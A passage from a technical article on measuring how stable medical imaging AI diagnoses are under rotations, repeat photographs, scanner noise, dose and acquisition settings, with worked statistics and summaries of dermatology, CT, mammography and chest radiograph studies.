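and the share of patients who flip under any of the K transformations is

A_K = (patients whose answer changes under at least one of T₁ to T_K) / (all patients)

The last measure is the loss of sensitivity and specificity. Suppose that among n diseased patients, b go from positive to negative and c go from negative to positive. Then

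loss of sensitivity = (b − c) / n

The loss of specificity is the same calculation among the healthy patients, with new false alarms as b and cleared ones as c.

Papers use these names loosely. *Feature-level augmentation to improve robustness of deep neural networks to affine transformations* (2022) uses "mean flip rate" for how often the answer changes from one image to the next in a series of gradually altered copies. Suppose a radiograph is turned in steps of 1 degree up to 10, and the answer is positive up to 4 degrees and negative from 5 onwards. The answer changes between neighbouring images once in ten steps, or 10 percent, but it differs from the answer for the original at six of the ten angles, or 60 percent.

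### What accuracy and AUROC leave out

Suppose a model examines 1,000 patients, 100 of them diseased, and then examines tilted copies of the same images. The answers that change are these:

| | Positive to negative | Negative to positive |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased | 10 | 10 |
| Healthy | 10 | 10 |

Twenty patients lose a positive result and twenty gain one, so the number of positives doesn't change. Sensitivity, specificity and accuracy don't change either, because the tilt removes as many errors as it introduces among both diseased and healthy patients. But 40 patients get a different result, and for half of them a correct result becomes wrong. The flip rate is 4 percent overall, but 20 percent among the diseased and 2.2 percent among the healthy, which is a good reason to report the groups separately.

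The AUROC can reveal even less about how often diagnoses change. It depends only on the set of scores in each group, diseased and healthy, and not on which patient in the group has which score. If two diseased patients swap scores of 0.25 and 0.60, the AUROC stays the same, but at a threshold of 0.31 both diagnoses change.

Accuracy limits the flip rate when there are only two possible answers. Each flip means the model was wrong on either the original or the altered copy, so the flip rate can't exceed the sum of the two error rates. A model that is 95 percent accurate on both can flip its answer for at most 10 percent of patients. At 84 percent accuracy, the limit rises to 32 percent.

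Lemay, Hoebel and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the repeatability of deep learning models with Monte Carlo dropout*, measured both quantities on four tasks. Their disagreement rate compares the model's answers on different images of the same patient from the same visit. These are the results for ordinary models with two possible answers:

| Task | Disagreement rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Knee osteoarthritis | 5% | 95% |
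| Breast density | 22% | 84% |
| Retinopathy of prematurity (an eye disease of premature babies) | 31% | 81% |
| Precancer of the cervix | 23% | 73% |

The eye model was more accurate than the cervix model but less consistent, so ranking them by accuracy would give the wrong order for stability. The knee figure is not quite comparable with the others because that collection had only one image of each knee, and Lemay and colleagues made the second by mirroring it. In their most striking example, two photographs of the same precancerous cervix, taken on the same day, scored 0.01 and 0.98.

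The disagreement rate also depends on the number of possible answers. When the breast density model chose among four grades instead of two, its rate rose from 22 to 54 percent. With four grades, a score can cross any of three boundaries instead of one.

Chen, Foit and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?*, provide a larger example from microscope images of stained tissue. They compared a network's answer on each image with its combined answer over eight orientations (four quarter turns and their mirror images). On a test with 31 kinds of tissue, the two answers differed for 17 percent of images when the networks had been trained on everyday photographs, but accuracy, averaged over the 31 kinds, changed by only 2 percentage points. Some answers changed from one wrong kind of tissue to another, which doesn't affect accuracy.

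### Why the "any of K" figure rises with K

Adding a transformation to a test can turn a stable patient into one who flips, but it can never do the reverse. A_K therefore rises or stays level as K grows. If every transformation flipped 3 percent of patients independently of the others, the share flipping under at least one of them would be

A_K = 1 − 0.97ᴷ

which is 3 percent for one transformation, 26 percent for ten and 46 percent for twenty. Real flips are not independent, because a patient whose score is close to the threshold tends to flip under several transformations. The true figure lies somewhere between the largest single flip rate and the sum of them all.

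Changes in score also grow with the number of images when the images are real photographs. Hekler, Maron and colleagues (2023), in *Using Multiple Dermoscopic Photographs of One Lesion Improves Melanoma Classification*, trained a network to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from a nevus, an ordinary mole. They tested it on 656 suspicious lesions from eight German university hospitals. Dermatologists had photographed each lesion six times, varying the angle and position of the dermatoscope, a magnifying lens with its own light. The gap between a lesion's highest and lowest score averaged 0.094 over two photographs and 0.149 over three.

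The increase follows from arithmetic, because the gap between the highest and lowest of any three numbers is half the sum of the three gaps between pairs. If the photographs are interchangeable, the gap over three will average 1.5 times the gap over two, or 0.141 here, close to what Hekler and colleagues measured. The same factor holds for yes-or-no answers, so if the answer differs between two photographs for 10 percent of lesions, it will differ among three for 15 percent.

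The "any of K" figure is the percentage of images whose diagnosis changes under at least one of K transformations, so adding transformations can raise it but never lower it. A model with a figure of 15 percent over four transformations may therefore be less stable than one with 25 percent over forty. A useful report lists the flip rate for each transformation and gives K beside the combined figure. To compare two models, a tester has to run both on the same images with the same transformations.

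### The melanoma stress test

Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, applied these measures to networks that matched dermatologists at classifying skin lesions. The networks used a standard convolutional design, SE-ResNet-50, and were pretrained on everyday photographs. The researchers trained four models to distinguish melanoma from nevus, each on a different selection of images, such as only dermoscopic images or only those from one clinic. Each model averaged the scores of five networks. Most of the published figures are for Model A, which used all the training images, and the other models gave similar results.

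Three of the seven test sets were curated, meaning that someone had selected high-quality images. The other four came from routine care at two institutions in San Francisco, the Veterans Affairs Medical Center and the University of California. The most detailed results come from one of these four, a teledermatology set of lesions from consecutive patients whose doctors had sent photographs to a dermatologist for a remote opinion.

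The researchers asked 14 US dermatologists which lesions in the teledermatology set they would consider for biopsy. They then set the threshold at 20.9 percent, the score at which Model A was about as sensitive as the dermatologists. The same method gave a threshold of 31.0 percent for a curated set of dermoscopic images, which 157 German dermatologists had judged earlier. Because the thresholds are matched to the doctors' decisions, each flip represents a change between a possible biopsy and reassurance. Few doctors would wait for even odds of melanoma before acting, so a threshold of 50 percent would have been simpler but less realistic.

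The stress test rotated the images, flipped them horizontally and changed their brightness and contrast. The researchers then sorted the lesions into four groups:

- consistently correct: the right answer on the original and on every altered copy
- correct original, wrong transformed: the right answer on the original and a wrong one on at least one copy
- wrong original, correct transformed: the wrong answer on the original and the right one on at least one copy
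- consistently wrong: the wrong answer every time

The two middle groups together make up the "any of K" figure. In the teledermatology set, they held 16 of 101 lesions, or 15.8 percent. Across the test sets, the transformations produced a false positive or a false negative for 6.5 to 22 percent of lesions. Lesions whose answer improved are included because a clinic has only one photograph and can't know whether it is a version the model gets right. The consistently wrong group also matters, because a model can give the same answer for every version of a photograph and still miss a melanoma.

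The article lists the four kinds of transformation but doesn't give the number of angles or brightness levels counted, so readers don't know K. This makes the 15.8 percent hard to compare with figures from other studies, and it leaves unclear how much of the total came from rotation alone.

Young and colleagues write that their standard augmentation, the altered copies that developers add to the training data, included the same transformations, rotation among them. They call the networks' sensitivity to these transformations surprising and suggest that training can cover only a sample of the endless possible angles. The experiment had no model trained without rotated images, so it can't show how much the augmentation helped. It does show that a model trained with rotated images still needs to be tested on them.

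The researchers also looked at real repeat photographs. Clinics often take several pictures of a lesion in one session, from different angles and distances, with and without a dermatoscope. In the teledermatology set, 24 of the 79 lesions with more than one picture (30 percent) got inconsistent answers at the same threshold. This is nearly twice the share for the artificial changes, although the two figures cover different numbers of lesions and versions. A second photograph also changes several things together, such as distance, focus, glare and the stretch of the skin, while the stress test altered an existing picture.

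### How a median change of 0.014 flips one lesion in six

Model A's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by a median of only 0.014 across the three test sets that dermatologists had also judged. Such a small median change seems at first inconsistent with 16 flips among 101 lesions.

Part of the answer is that flips come largely from the upper end of the distribution, while the median describes the middle. Young and colleagues report an interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles) of 0.035. Absolute changes cannot be negative, so the 75th percentile must be at least 0.035, which means a quarter of the changes were at least two and a half times the median. The "any of K" rule then uses the most damaging change to each lesion, which is usually much larger than a typical one.

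The rest depends on how many lesions score near the threshold. When changes are small compared with the spread of scores, the flip rate for one transformation is roughly

F ≈ d × (mean absolute change)

where d is the density of patients at the threshold. If 10 percent of patients have scores in a band 0.1 wide around the threshold, d is 0.10 / 0.1 = 1, and a mean change of 0.03 flips about 3 percent of patients. For the "any of K" figure, the mean change gives way to the mean gap between a patient's highest and lowest score over all versions, including the original. With d = 1, a gap averaging 0.16 would account for Young and colleagues' 15.8 percent. If scores were twice as dense around 0.209, a gap of 0.08 would be enough. The formula contains the mean and not the median, so a report that gives only the median leaves out the number that matters.

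Chen and colleagues tested whether position or movement determines which images flip. For every tissue image, they measured its distance from the boundary between the network's two leading answers and how far the eight orientations spread it towards or away from that boundary. They then used the AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, to measure how well each quantity separated the images that flipped from those that didn't. Distance from the boundary scored 0.947, and the amount of movement only 0.586.

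That result also explains why some networks flip less than others. Rotation moved images about as much in networks trained on tissue images as in networks trained on everyday photographs. But in the test with 31 kinds of tissue, the tissue-trained networks placed images farther from the boundaries. The eight orientations therefore straddled a boundary for 9.9 percent of images in those networks, compared with 33.9 percent in the others. The size of the movement still matters when it is close to zero. Chen and colleagues included one network designed to respond identically to all eight orientations, and combining its answers over them brought no gain on average, as expected if nothing moved.

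### A certified product on repeat photographs

Young and colleagues built their own research models. In *Robustness of a neural network approved for skin cancer diagnosis*, Zimmermann, Winkler and colleagues instead tested Moleanalyzer-Pro, a commercial melanoma classifier certified as a medical device in Europe. They took 2,744 dermoscopic images of 385 lesions in Heidelberg, repeating each picture at two magnifications and with the camera turned in 90-degree steps. They did not alter the images with software, which avoided the blur and empty corners that digital rotation can introduce.

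The product did well on the first picture of each lesion, with an AUROC of 0.947. Over the repeats, its score changed by 0.102 on average, and its answer changed with a probability of 7.5 percent. By the formula above, d would be 0.075 / 0.102, or about 0.7, so somewhat fewer scores fell near the threshold than if they were evenly spread.

The Heidelberg figure of 7.5 percent is a rate per picture, and each lesion had about seven pictures. The share of lesions with at least one changed answer must be higher, unless every lesion whose answer changed did so in every repeat. The figure therefore should not be read as half the instability that Young and colleagues found.

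Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that the product is highly robust, partly because the intraclass correlation was 0.872. This statistic is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between lesions rather than between pictures of the same lesion. It is high when the lesions differ greatly, as they do in a set that ranges from plain moles to thick melanomas. Like the AUROC, it can be high even when borderline patients get unreliable answers. The researchers acknowledge the occasional changes of class, and they recommend using the product to support a doctor's decision, not replace it.

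### How certain the figures are

Sixteen flips among 101 lesions is a small sample, and another 101 lesions would give a different count. The Wilson interval, which behaves better with small counts than the usual plus-or-minus formula, puts 95 percent limits on the underlying rate:

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 16/101, n = 101 and z = 1.96, the centre is 0.171 and the margin 0.071, so the interval runs from 10 to 24 percent. For the repeat photographs, where the diagnosis flipped for 24 of 79 lesions, it runs from 21 to 41 percent. Both tests rule out a flip rate of 1 or 2 percent, but a hospital still couldn't tell from the first whether to expect about one flip in ten or one in five, or from the second whether to expect about one in five or two in five.

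The interval assumes that the lesions are independent, but one person can contribute several. Zimmermann and colleagues' 385 lesions came from 233 patients. The ISIC Archive's *Repeated Dermoscopic Images of Melanocytic Lesions*, a collection for this kind of test, has five pictures in each series and covers 116 lesions from 66 patients. Diagnoses of moles on the same skin under the same lighting may flip together, in which case the interval should be wider than the formula gives. The usual remedy is to draw patients at random, with all their lesions, thousands of times and measure how much the flip rate varies between draws.

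Comparing sensitivity before and after a transformation requires a paired test because the same patients appear in both sets of images. Suppose a model detects 170 of 200 diseased patients on the original images and 160 on tilted copies, with 15 patients changing from positive to negative and five from negative to positive. The other 180 got the same result twice, so they provide no information about the direction of change. McNemar's test therefore uses only the 20 patients whose results changed. The probability that 20 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 15 to 5 is 4 percent, so the loss is unlikely to be due to chance. Sensitivity fell by 5 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.7 to 9.3. A test that treated the two sets of results as coming from different patients would give a probability of 19 percent, and the tester might wrongly dismiss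 the loss.

McNemar's test detects a net shift towards more or fewer positives, but it can't show that individual answers are stable. In the example of 1,000 patients, 20 flipped each way, so the test finds no difference even though 40 answers changed. A report therefore needs to include the flip rate as well.

Testers can also make a trivial difference look significant by resampling the data. Hekler and colleagues compared two ways of combining several views of a lesion and reported AUROCs of 0.930 and 0.929 as significantly different (p < 0.001). They had calculated each AUROC over 1,000 random redraws of the lesions. Almost any gap will be significant in a test that treats redraws as independent data, because testers can add more redraws without examining another patient. When they repeated the analysis with different photographs, the other method sometimes scored higher, and they concluded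 that the two were equally accurate in practice.

### When human readers disagree with themselves

Doctors also change their minds about the same image. Studies of this usually report Cohen's kappa, which corrects the observed agreement p₀ for the agreement pₑ that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *Interobserver and Intraobserver Agreement of Sonographic BIRADS Lexicon*, two observers read ultrasound images of breast masses twice. For the final category, which rates how suspicious a mass looks, one observer's two readings agreed with a kappa of 0.64 and the other's with a kappa of 0.83. Agreement can be lower for skin lesions. Six young dermatologists judged 45 pigmented lesions twice, a month apart. Their overall kappa was only 0.42, and the least consistent dermatologist's was 0.12.

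The flip rate that corresponds to a given kappa depends on the mix of cases. With two possible answers, a kappa of 0.64 means that 18 percent of answers change if half the cases are positive, but only 6.5 percent if a tenth are. The mix affects plain percentages too. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* covers more than 400,000 women in the English breast screening programme, each with two independent readers. The readers agreed more often about women without cancer, because most of those mammograms plainly gave no reason for recall. A model's flip rate will likewise be lower in a set full of easy, healthy cases.

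We can instead convert the model's figures to kappa. Zimmermann and colleagues' sensitivity and specificity imply that the model called about 106 of the 385 lesions positive on the first picture, or 27.5 percent. If the repeats had the same share of positives, chance agreement would be 0.275² + 0.725² = 0.60, and the observed agreement of 92.5 percent would give a kappa of about 0.81. That is close to the kappa of the more consistent of the two ultrasound observers and far above that of the young dermatologists.

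It would be unreasonable to reject a model for having a flip rate above zero if it is as consistent as a good specialist. Some lesions are borderline, and any reader, human or AI, will change some answers on a test set full of them.

But the human studies measured how often readers changed their judgement when they saw the same image twice. A network of the kind tested here returns the same score when given the same file twice, so it would get a perfect kappa on that test. Its diagnosis changes only when the picture is altered, for example by a quarter turn, which few dermatologists would see as a reason to reconsider. To compare the two fairly, researchers would show doctors the original and the altered copy some weeks apart, mixed with pairs of identical images, and count how many extra changes of judgement the alteration causes. If a model changes its diagnosis on 8 percent of tilted images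 and tilting doesn't make the doctors any less consistent, then the doctors' inconsistency on identical images doesn't justify the model's changes.

Human inconsistency also doesn't excuse the most harmful flips, which come with no sign of doubt. A doctor who is unsure about a mole can photograph it again or ask a colleague. Model A's confidence scores didn't reliably show when a result was doubtful. On the teledermatology set they implied 90.7 percent accuracy, but the model was right 77.2 percent of the time. The cervix model's scores of 0.98 and 0.01 both indicated near certainty, so a nurse with only the second photograph would have had no reason to take another.

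## Testing real differences in scanners, settings and image processing

An archived radiograph is the product of one detector and one version of the manufacturer's processing software. A tester can rotate or darken the stored image but can't recover what another machine would have recorded from the same chest. The altered copies also contain only the differences the tester thought of. A new scanner may change noise, sharpness and the contrast between tissues together, in proportions that few people outside the manufacturer know.

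If a hospital keeps the raw data, staff can test an update to the image-processing software by processing the same exposures with the old and new versions and running the model on both. The patient, position and dose are identical, so any change in the model's score comes from the software. CT allows the same comparison, because one set of measurements can produce a smooth or a sharp image depending on the reconstruction filter. Hospitals often delete raw CT data within days or weeks, so someone has to save it before the update.

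A new machine or a new dose setting calls for something else. These are the main options:

| Design | What stays the same | What is missing or changes as well | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation from the scanner's physics | Patient, disease and position | Any effect that nobody programmed | Computer time |
| Phantom (an object that imitates the body) scanned repeatedly | The object and its position | Real disease and the variety of real bodies | The phantom and scanner time |
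| Removed tissue scanned repeatedly | The tissue, including any tumour | The living body around it | Consent, ethics approval and staff |
| Patients imaged twice | The patient and usually the disease | Position, breathing and time | A second scan, with more radiation for X-ray and CT |
| Images from a new site | Only the model | Patients, machines, disease rates and labels | Data agreements and expert labels |

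The designs further down the table are more realistic and mostly more expensive, but their results are harder to interpret. For example, if a model does worse at a new hospital, the scanner is only one of several possible causes.

### Simulating a CT scanner

CT suits simulation because its noise has a well-understood source. Along one ray through the body, the average number of X-ray photons that reach the detector is

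N = Q₀ × e^(−S)

where Q₀ is the number that would arrive with nothing in the way and S is the total attenuation along the ray. The actual count varies by about √N, so the relative error is 1/√N. Water attenuates a typical CT beam by about 0.18 per centimetre. A ray through 40 centimetres of water therefore delivers about one thirty-seventh as many photons as a ray through 20, and its relative error is six times as large. Reconstruction then spreads each ray's error along a line across the slice, which is why wide body parts such as the shoulders show streaks. Adding an independent random number to each finished pixel doesn't produce this pattern.

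In *Robustness Testing of Black-Box Models Against CT Degradation Through Test-Time Augmentation*, Highton, Chong and colleagues (2024) use this physics to build a test for hospitals that can't see inside the product they are considering. They start with a few of the hospital's own scans, on which an expert has outlined the organ or marked the nodules. Their program smooths away the existing noise, calculates the measurements a scanner would have made, adds noise to those measurements and reconstructs the slice. The researchers first tune the simulated noise to match the pattern in the original scan, then lower Q₀ to imitate a smaller dose. For metal implants, they insert a steel cylinder into the spine before calculating the measurements, so the reconstruction produces the streaks. For movement, they rotate all the slices on one side of a chosen level.

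They demonstrated the method on research models they had trained themselves. These are the results for outlining the liver on 30 scans. The losses are weighted averages over several severity levels.

| Model | Overlap with the expert's outline, original scans | Loss under noise | Loss under metal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-UNet | 0.808 | 0.123 | 0.111 |
| 3D-UNet with augmentation | 0.862 | 0.128 | 0.106 |
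| 3D-UNet with a narrow range of CT values | 0.908 | 0.217 | 0.155 |
| nnU-Net | 0.962 | 0.061 | 0.070 |

The third model received only CT values from −60 to 160 HU, the range around the liver. This made it more accurate than the other two 3D-UNets on the original scans, but it lost the most accuracy under noise because strong noise pushes many values outside that range. A hospital that compared only the first column would miss this weakness. Highton and colleagues also write that augmentation made the 3D-UNet more robust to noise, but their figures show a slightly larger loss with augmentation. The difference is 0.005 on 30 scans, which is weak evidence either way.

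The ranking also depends on the defect. In lung nodule detection, RetinaNet's score fell by only 0.001 under noise but by 0.228 under metal artifacts, on a scale from 0 to 1. A hospital with many spinal surgery patients would therefore learn little from the noise result.

Highton and colleagues weighted each noise level by how often it occurred in the lung scans. The typical scan had noise of 4 HU. Added noise of 10 HU got 82 percent of the total weight, 20 HU got 16 percent, and anything above 50 HU got none. This avoids penalizing a model for errors at noise levels the scanner never produces. If the hospital later lowers its doses, the weights will be out of date.

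Several of the researchers work for Aival, a company that tests medical AI, and they didn't test a commercial product. Their simulation uses filtered back projection, a classic reconstruction method. Many current scanners use other methods, which give noise a different texture.

### Scanning a phantom 150 times

Testing whether simulated noise predicts what a real scanner does requires scanning the same object many times. *Experimental and Numerical Investigations on Robustness* (Peng, Shen and colleagues, 2023) did this using a life-size phantom with a synthetic skeleton, lungs, liver and kidneys. The network in the study sorted CT slices into four body regions: brain and neck; chest; abdomen and pelvis; and legs and feet. Its average F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 99.7 percent.

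They chose one slice in the middle of each region and scanned it 150 times at 200 mAs, their clinic's usual level for high-quality scans, and 150 times at 25 mAs, the lowest the scanner allowed. The mAs value is the tube current multiplied by the exposure time, and the dose is proportional to it. Noise is proportional to 1/√mAs, so it was about 2.8 times (√8) as high at the lower setting.

At 200 mAs, almost no answers changed. At 25 mAs, the network's answer differed from its answer on a noise-free average in 57.3 percent of the chest scans, 28.7 percent of the leg scans, 18 percent of the brain scans and none of the abdomen scans. The network classified all 86 of the changed chest scans as abdomen. The simulation had predicted 59.6 percent for the chest. None of the differences between simulation and experiment was statistically significant, which is good evidence that the simulation is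 accurate for this scanner.

The 57.3 percent figure comes from testing a single chest slice under repeated noise. It doesn't mean that the model would get more than half of low-dose chest scans wrong, because other slices could lie further from the boundary between two answers.

Peng and colleagues then trained the network 100 times with the same data and settings. Only the random choices made during training differed, such as which images the network saw together. The average F1 score stayed near 99 percent, but 14 of the 100 networks changed some of their answers at 25 mAs. Across all 100, the answer for the chest slice changed in only 1.23 percent of scans on average, so the original network was far less stable than a typical one. The researchers had picked it from ten candidates because it had the highest F1 score on the test images. Choosing by accuracy therefore didn't ensure stability,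 though one case doesn't show that accurate networks are unstable. A stability test applies only to the network tested, so a manufacturer who retrains a product with the same data and settings needs to repeat the test.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their network was small and could recognise a region by the size and outline of the body. A model that looks for lung nodules depends on much finer detail, so they don't expect the percentages to carry over. They suggest 3D-printed nodules as a next step.

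Newer phantom studies vary more than the dose. *Robustness of radiomics-based machine learning to real-world MRI distribution shifts* (2026) uses 16 fruits of four types, scanned with five MRI sequences. Fruit is a sensible choice for testing a classifier because everybody agrees on the correct labels. Martín (2026) uses phantom scans at five dose levels from CT scanners at several centres, so the effect of dose can be separated from that of the scanner. One aim is to test whether a low dose affects a foundation model, a large network pretrained for many uses, less than it affects smaller networks or fixed formulas for texture.

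### Mammography settings, and the same breast under different ones

Real patients have the variety that a phantom lacks, but their settings are not chosen at random. In *Physical imaging parameter variation drives domain shift*, Kilim, Olar and colleagues (2022) used mammograms from three Hungarian hospitals, with twelve recorded settings and measurements for each image, including exposure time, dose, compression force and breast thickness. They trained a network on 2,000 images from one hospital to tell whether a woman was under or over 58. They used age as a stand-in for cancer because age is recorded exactly, whereas cancer labels can vary with the radiologist who assigned them.

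They compressed the twelve values into two coordinates and measured how far each test image lay from the centre of the training images. Accuracy fell as the distance grew, by up to 10 percent. This also happened within a single hospital, where accuracy was lower on images taken with unfamiliar settings. In a second experiment, they trained only on images from the centre of the first hospital's range and tested on images in rings at increasing distances. At the same distance, accuracy was nearly the same for images from different hospitals, with one exception. The settings were therefore a better guide to the likely error than the hospital was.

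This approach is weakened by the settings' dependence on the breast. Mammography machines usually choose the exposure automatically, and a thick or dense breast needs more X-rays. Two of the twelve values, thickness and compression force, partly describe the woman. An image far from the training centre may therefore show an unusual breast as well as unusual settings, and either could cause the error. Kilim and colleagues checked for a link with age by trying to predict the age group from the settings alone. They got 56.75 percent right, where guessing would get 50, so the settings predict age poorly, but this check didn't cover breast size or density.

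Separating the two causes requires imaging the same breast with different settings, which is hard to justify in a patient because of the radiation dose. Hernández, Pakarinen and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic approach to study the effects of acquisition parameters*, plan to use breasts that surgeons have already removed. Their protocol allows for up to 100 patients with breast cancer and 100 without, all having the operation for their own medical reasons. Staff will image each sample on two machines across a grid of tube voltages and mAs values, vary the compression and thickness as far as the tissue allows, and save every image in both raw and processed form.

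This means the exposure no longer depends on the breast, because the same tissue is imaged at settings the machine would never have selected for it. The researchers can also run published cancer-detection models on images of the same breasts taken at different settings. But removed tissue spreads differently under the compression plate and has no chest muscle behind it. Cancers that lead to a mastectomy may also be larger than many found in screening, so a model could find them easily at every setting. The sample size is based on how many patients the hospital can recruit, not on a statistical calculation, and the protocol doesn't yet report results.

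Lotter and colleagues found that acquisition settings affected both AI and radiologists in screening mammography, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads*. A drop in a model's accuracy at a particular setting may simply mean that the images are harder to read, so a test should include radiologists reading the same images.

If repeated imaging is impossible, statistics can partly separate the effect of a setting from other differences between groups of images. A mixed-effects model is a regression that estimates the effect of a setting while giving each group, such as each dataset, its own baseline. *How Sensitive Are Radiomic AI Models to Acquisition Parameters?* (Gil, Sanchez and Sanchez, 2026) applies one to AI for lung cancer in CT, to find the ranges of scan settings in which the AI performs more reliably across datasets. The method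 needs settings that vary within the groups. If one hospital always uses thin slices and another always uses thick ones, a regression cannot separate the effect of slice thickness from other differences between the hospitals.

### Imaging a patient twice

Many archives contain repeat images of real patients, because doctors order a second scan when the first was poor or when the patient moves to another hospital. Examples described earlier include the children with two views of one hand and the lesions photographed several times. Researchers can also plan repeat images of volunteers using MRI, ultrasound or photography, because these don't use X-rays.

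Two scans of one person differ even on the same machine, so a tester who scans each volunteer once on machine A and once on machine B can't tell how much of the change in score comes from the machine. To find out, the tester can scan each volunteer a second time on A, having them get up and lie down again between the two A scans.

Suppose the difference between the two scores from A has a standard deviation of 0.04, and the difference between a score from A and one from B has a standard deviation of 0.05. If the sources of variation are independent, their variances add, so the change of machine contributes √(0.05² − 0.04²) = 0.03. Without the third scan, the tester would attribute the whole 0.05 to the machine. The average difference needs a separate check, because a constant shift, such as scores from B being 0.03 higher for everyone, is easy to correct, while a scatter of 0.03 in both directions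 isn't.

The order of the scans should vary between volunteers, and the gap between scans should be short enough that the disease can't have changed. Pairs of scans from archives are often too far apart for this. For example, a patient may have a second chest radiograph two days after the first because their pneumonia got worse.

### Photographs of chest radiographs

In many clinics, doctors photograph an X-ray film or a screen with a phone and send the picture to a colleague. These pictures can have glare, tilt, blur and moiré, the wavy stripes that appear when a camera photographs a screen. Phillips, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2020) created *CheXphoto*, a public collection for testing how well models read such pictures. They mounted a phone on a tripod in front of a monitor and automatically photographed 10,507 radiographs of 3,000 patients, changing the room, the lighting or the phone's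 position after every few hundred. A doctor photographed 1,000 of the radiographs again by hand.

The collection also includes simulated photographs of the same radiographs, made with software that alters contrast, adds glare and stripes, and moves the corners by up to 5 percent to imitate a slanted camera. Because each radiograph has both versions, a tester can check whether a model's results on simulated photographs predict its results on real ones. Another 200 pictures show physical films on a light box, which is closer to practice in clinics without digital equipment.

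Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *CheXternal*, ran eight models from a public competition on photographs of 668 radiographs that the models had not seen in training. A doctor took the pictures with an iPhone and had five seconds for each, as in a busy clinic. The patient, the exposure and the correct answer all stayed the same, so only the photographing could change the result. Besides the AUROC, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which depends on the threshold. With TP and TN for the correct positive and negative answers, and FP and FN for the false ones, it is

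MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

A value of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. These are the averages for the eight models, with three radiologists for comparison:

| Finding | AUROC, original / photograph | MCC, original / photograph | Radiologists' MCC, originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.934 / 0.921 | 0.643 / 0.580 | 0.566 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.960 / 0.950 | 0.621 / 0.571 | 0.671 |
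| Collapsed lung tissue | 0.885 / 0.882 | 0.587 / 0.574 | 0.548 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.926 / 0.917 | 0.550 / 0.556 | 0.507 |
| Consolidation (filled air spaces) | 0.918 / 0.914 | 0.336 / 0.316 | 0.359 |

The average MCC fell from 0.570 to 0.534, and all eight models did significantly worse on the photographs. Three of the eight did significantly worse than the radiologists, but the radiologists had read the original images, which put the models at a disadvantage.

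The losses were concentrated in two findings. For an enlarged heart, the AUROC fell by only 0.013 while the MCC fell by 0.063. The two scales are not interchangeable, but this pattern would be expected if photographing the images moved many scores in the same direction past a fixed threshold. A new threshold would then recover part of the loss. Rajpurkar and colleagues don't report how many individual answers changed, though they could have counted these from their paired images.

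### The same models at another hospital

Rajpurkar and colleagues also tested the eight models, all trained on Stanford radiographs, on 420 radiographs from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The average MCC was 0.578, slightly higher than the 0.570 at Stanford. Taken alone, this suggests that the change of hospital did not hurt performance.

For an enlarged heart, however, the models' MCC fell by 0.126, from 0.643 to 0.517. The radiologists' MCC also fell, by 0.074, from 0.566 to 0.492. If the radiologists' loss measures how much harder the NIH images were, other causes, such as the equipment, could explain the remaining 0.05 or so of the models' loss. This correction is rough because different radiologists read the two sets. The researchers had also chosen the NIH images so that each finding was common, and the MCC changes with the share of diseased patients even if sensitivity and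 specificity don't.

Testing a model on images from a new site shows how well it works there, which is the most practical thing for a buyer to know, but it doesn't show what to fix. If performance drops, the hospital will usually need a phantom, repeat scans or reprocessed raw data to find out whether the scanner is the cause.

### When a model recognises the machine

Data from several machines can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose machine A serves an emergency department, where 60 of 100 patients have pneumonia, and machine B serves routine check-ups, where 5 of 100 do. Without using any information from the lungs, a network could identify the machine from its noise or edge enhancement and give every image from A a score of 0.60 and every image from B 0.05.

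The 65 diseased and 135 healthy patients form 8,775 pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient. The diseased patient has the higher score in 5,700 pairs, and the scores tie in 2,875. With each tie counted as half, the AUROC is 0.81, which many readers would take as evidence of a useful pneumonia detector. Among patients imaged on the same machine, however, all the scores are equal, so the AUROC is 0.50.

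A real network would probably base its score on both the machine and the appearance of the lungs. The odds of pneumonia are 60 to 40 on machine A and 5 to 95 on machine B. If a faint shadow doubles the odds, the same shadow gets a score of 0.75 on A and about 0.10 on B. This is defensible because a patient on A is more likely to have pneumonia, and doctors also consider such differences. But it works only while each machine scans the same mix of patients. If the hospital moves machine B to the emergency department, the model will keep giving low scores to patients scanned on it, even though they are now likely to be ill.

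Kilim and colleagues note that a network can still learn which site an image came from after state-of-the-art processing meant to remove differences between sites. The DICOM file may also fail to show how images differ. Two CT reconstructions can have the same filter name in the file but differ enough in texture for a simple program to separate them.

The easiest test is to calculate the AUROC separately for each machine. In the example, it drops from 0.81 to 0.50, which reveals the shortcut. *DDxBasis* applied the same principle when it compared typical cases with atypical ones. Another test is to black out the lungs and run the model again. If the AUROC stays well above 0.5, the model is using information from outside the lungs.

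A tester can also train a second network to identify the machine from the images. If it succeeds, the images contain that information, but the diagnostic model may not use it. Imaging the same patients on both machines gives the most direct evidence. Their disease is the same each time, so if the scores from A are consistently higher, the model is responding to the machine or its processing.

### When AI builds the image

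Some scanners now use a neural network to create the image itself, before any diagnostic model receives it. MRI doesn't record pixels directly. It measures how strongly the picture varies at each spatial frequency, from broad shading to fine detail. Measuring every frequency takes time, so accelerated MRI skips many of them. The measurement from receiver coil i is

yᵢ = M F Sᵢ x + zᵢ

where x is the true image, Sᵢ is the coil's sensitivity at each point, F is the Fourier transform (which turns a picture into its frequencies), M keeps only the frequencies that the scanner measures, and zᵢ is noise. At fourfold acceleration, M keeps a quarter of them. Many different images then fit the measurements almost equally well, and the network produces one that resembles its training images. If it is wrong, the result can still look like a clean scan.

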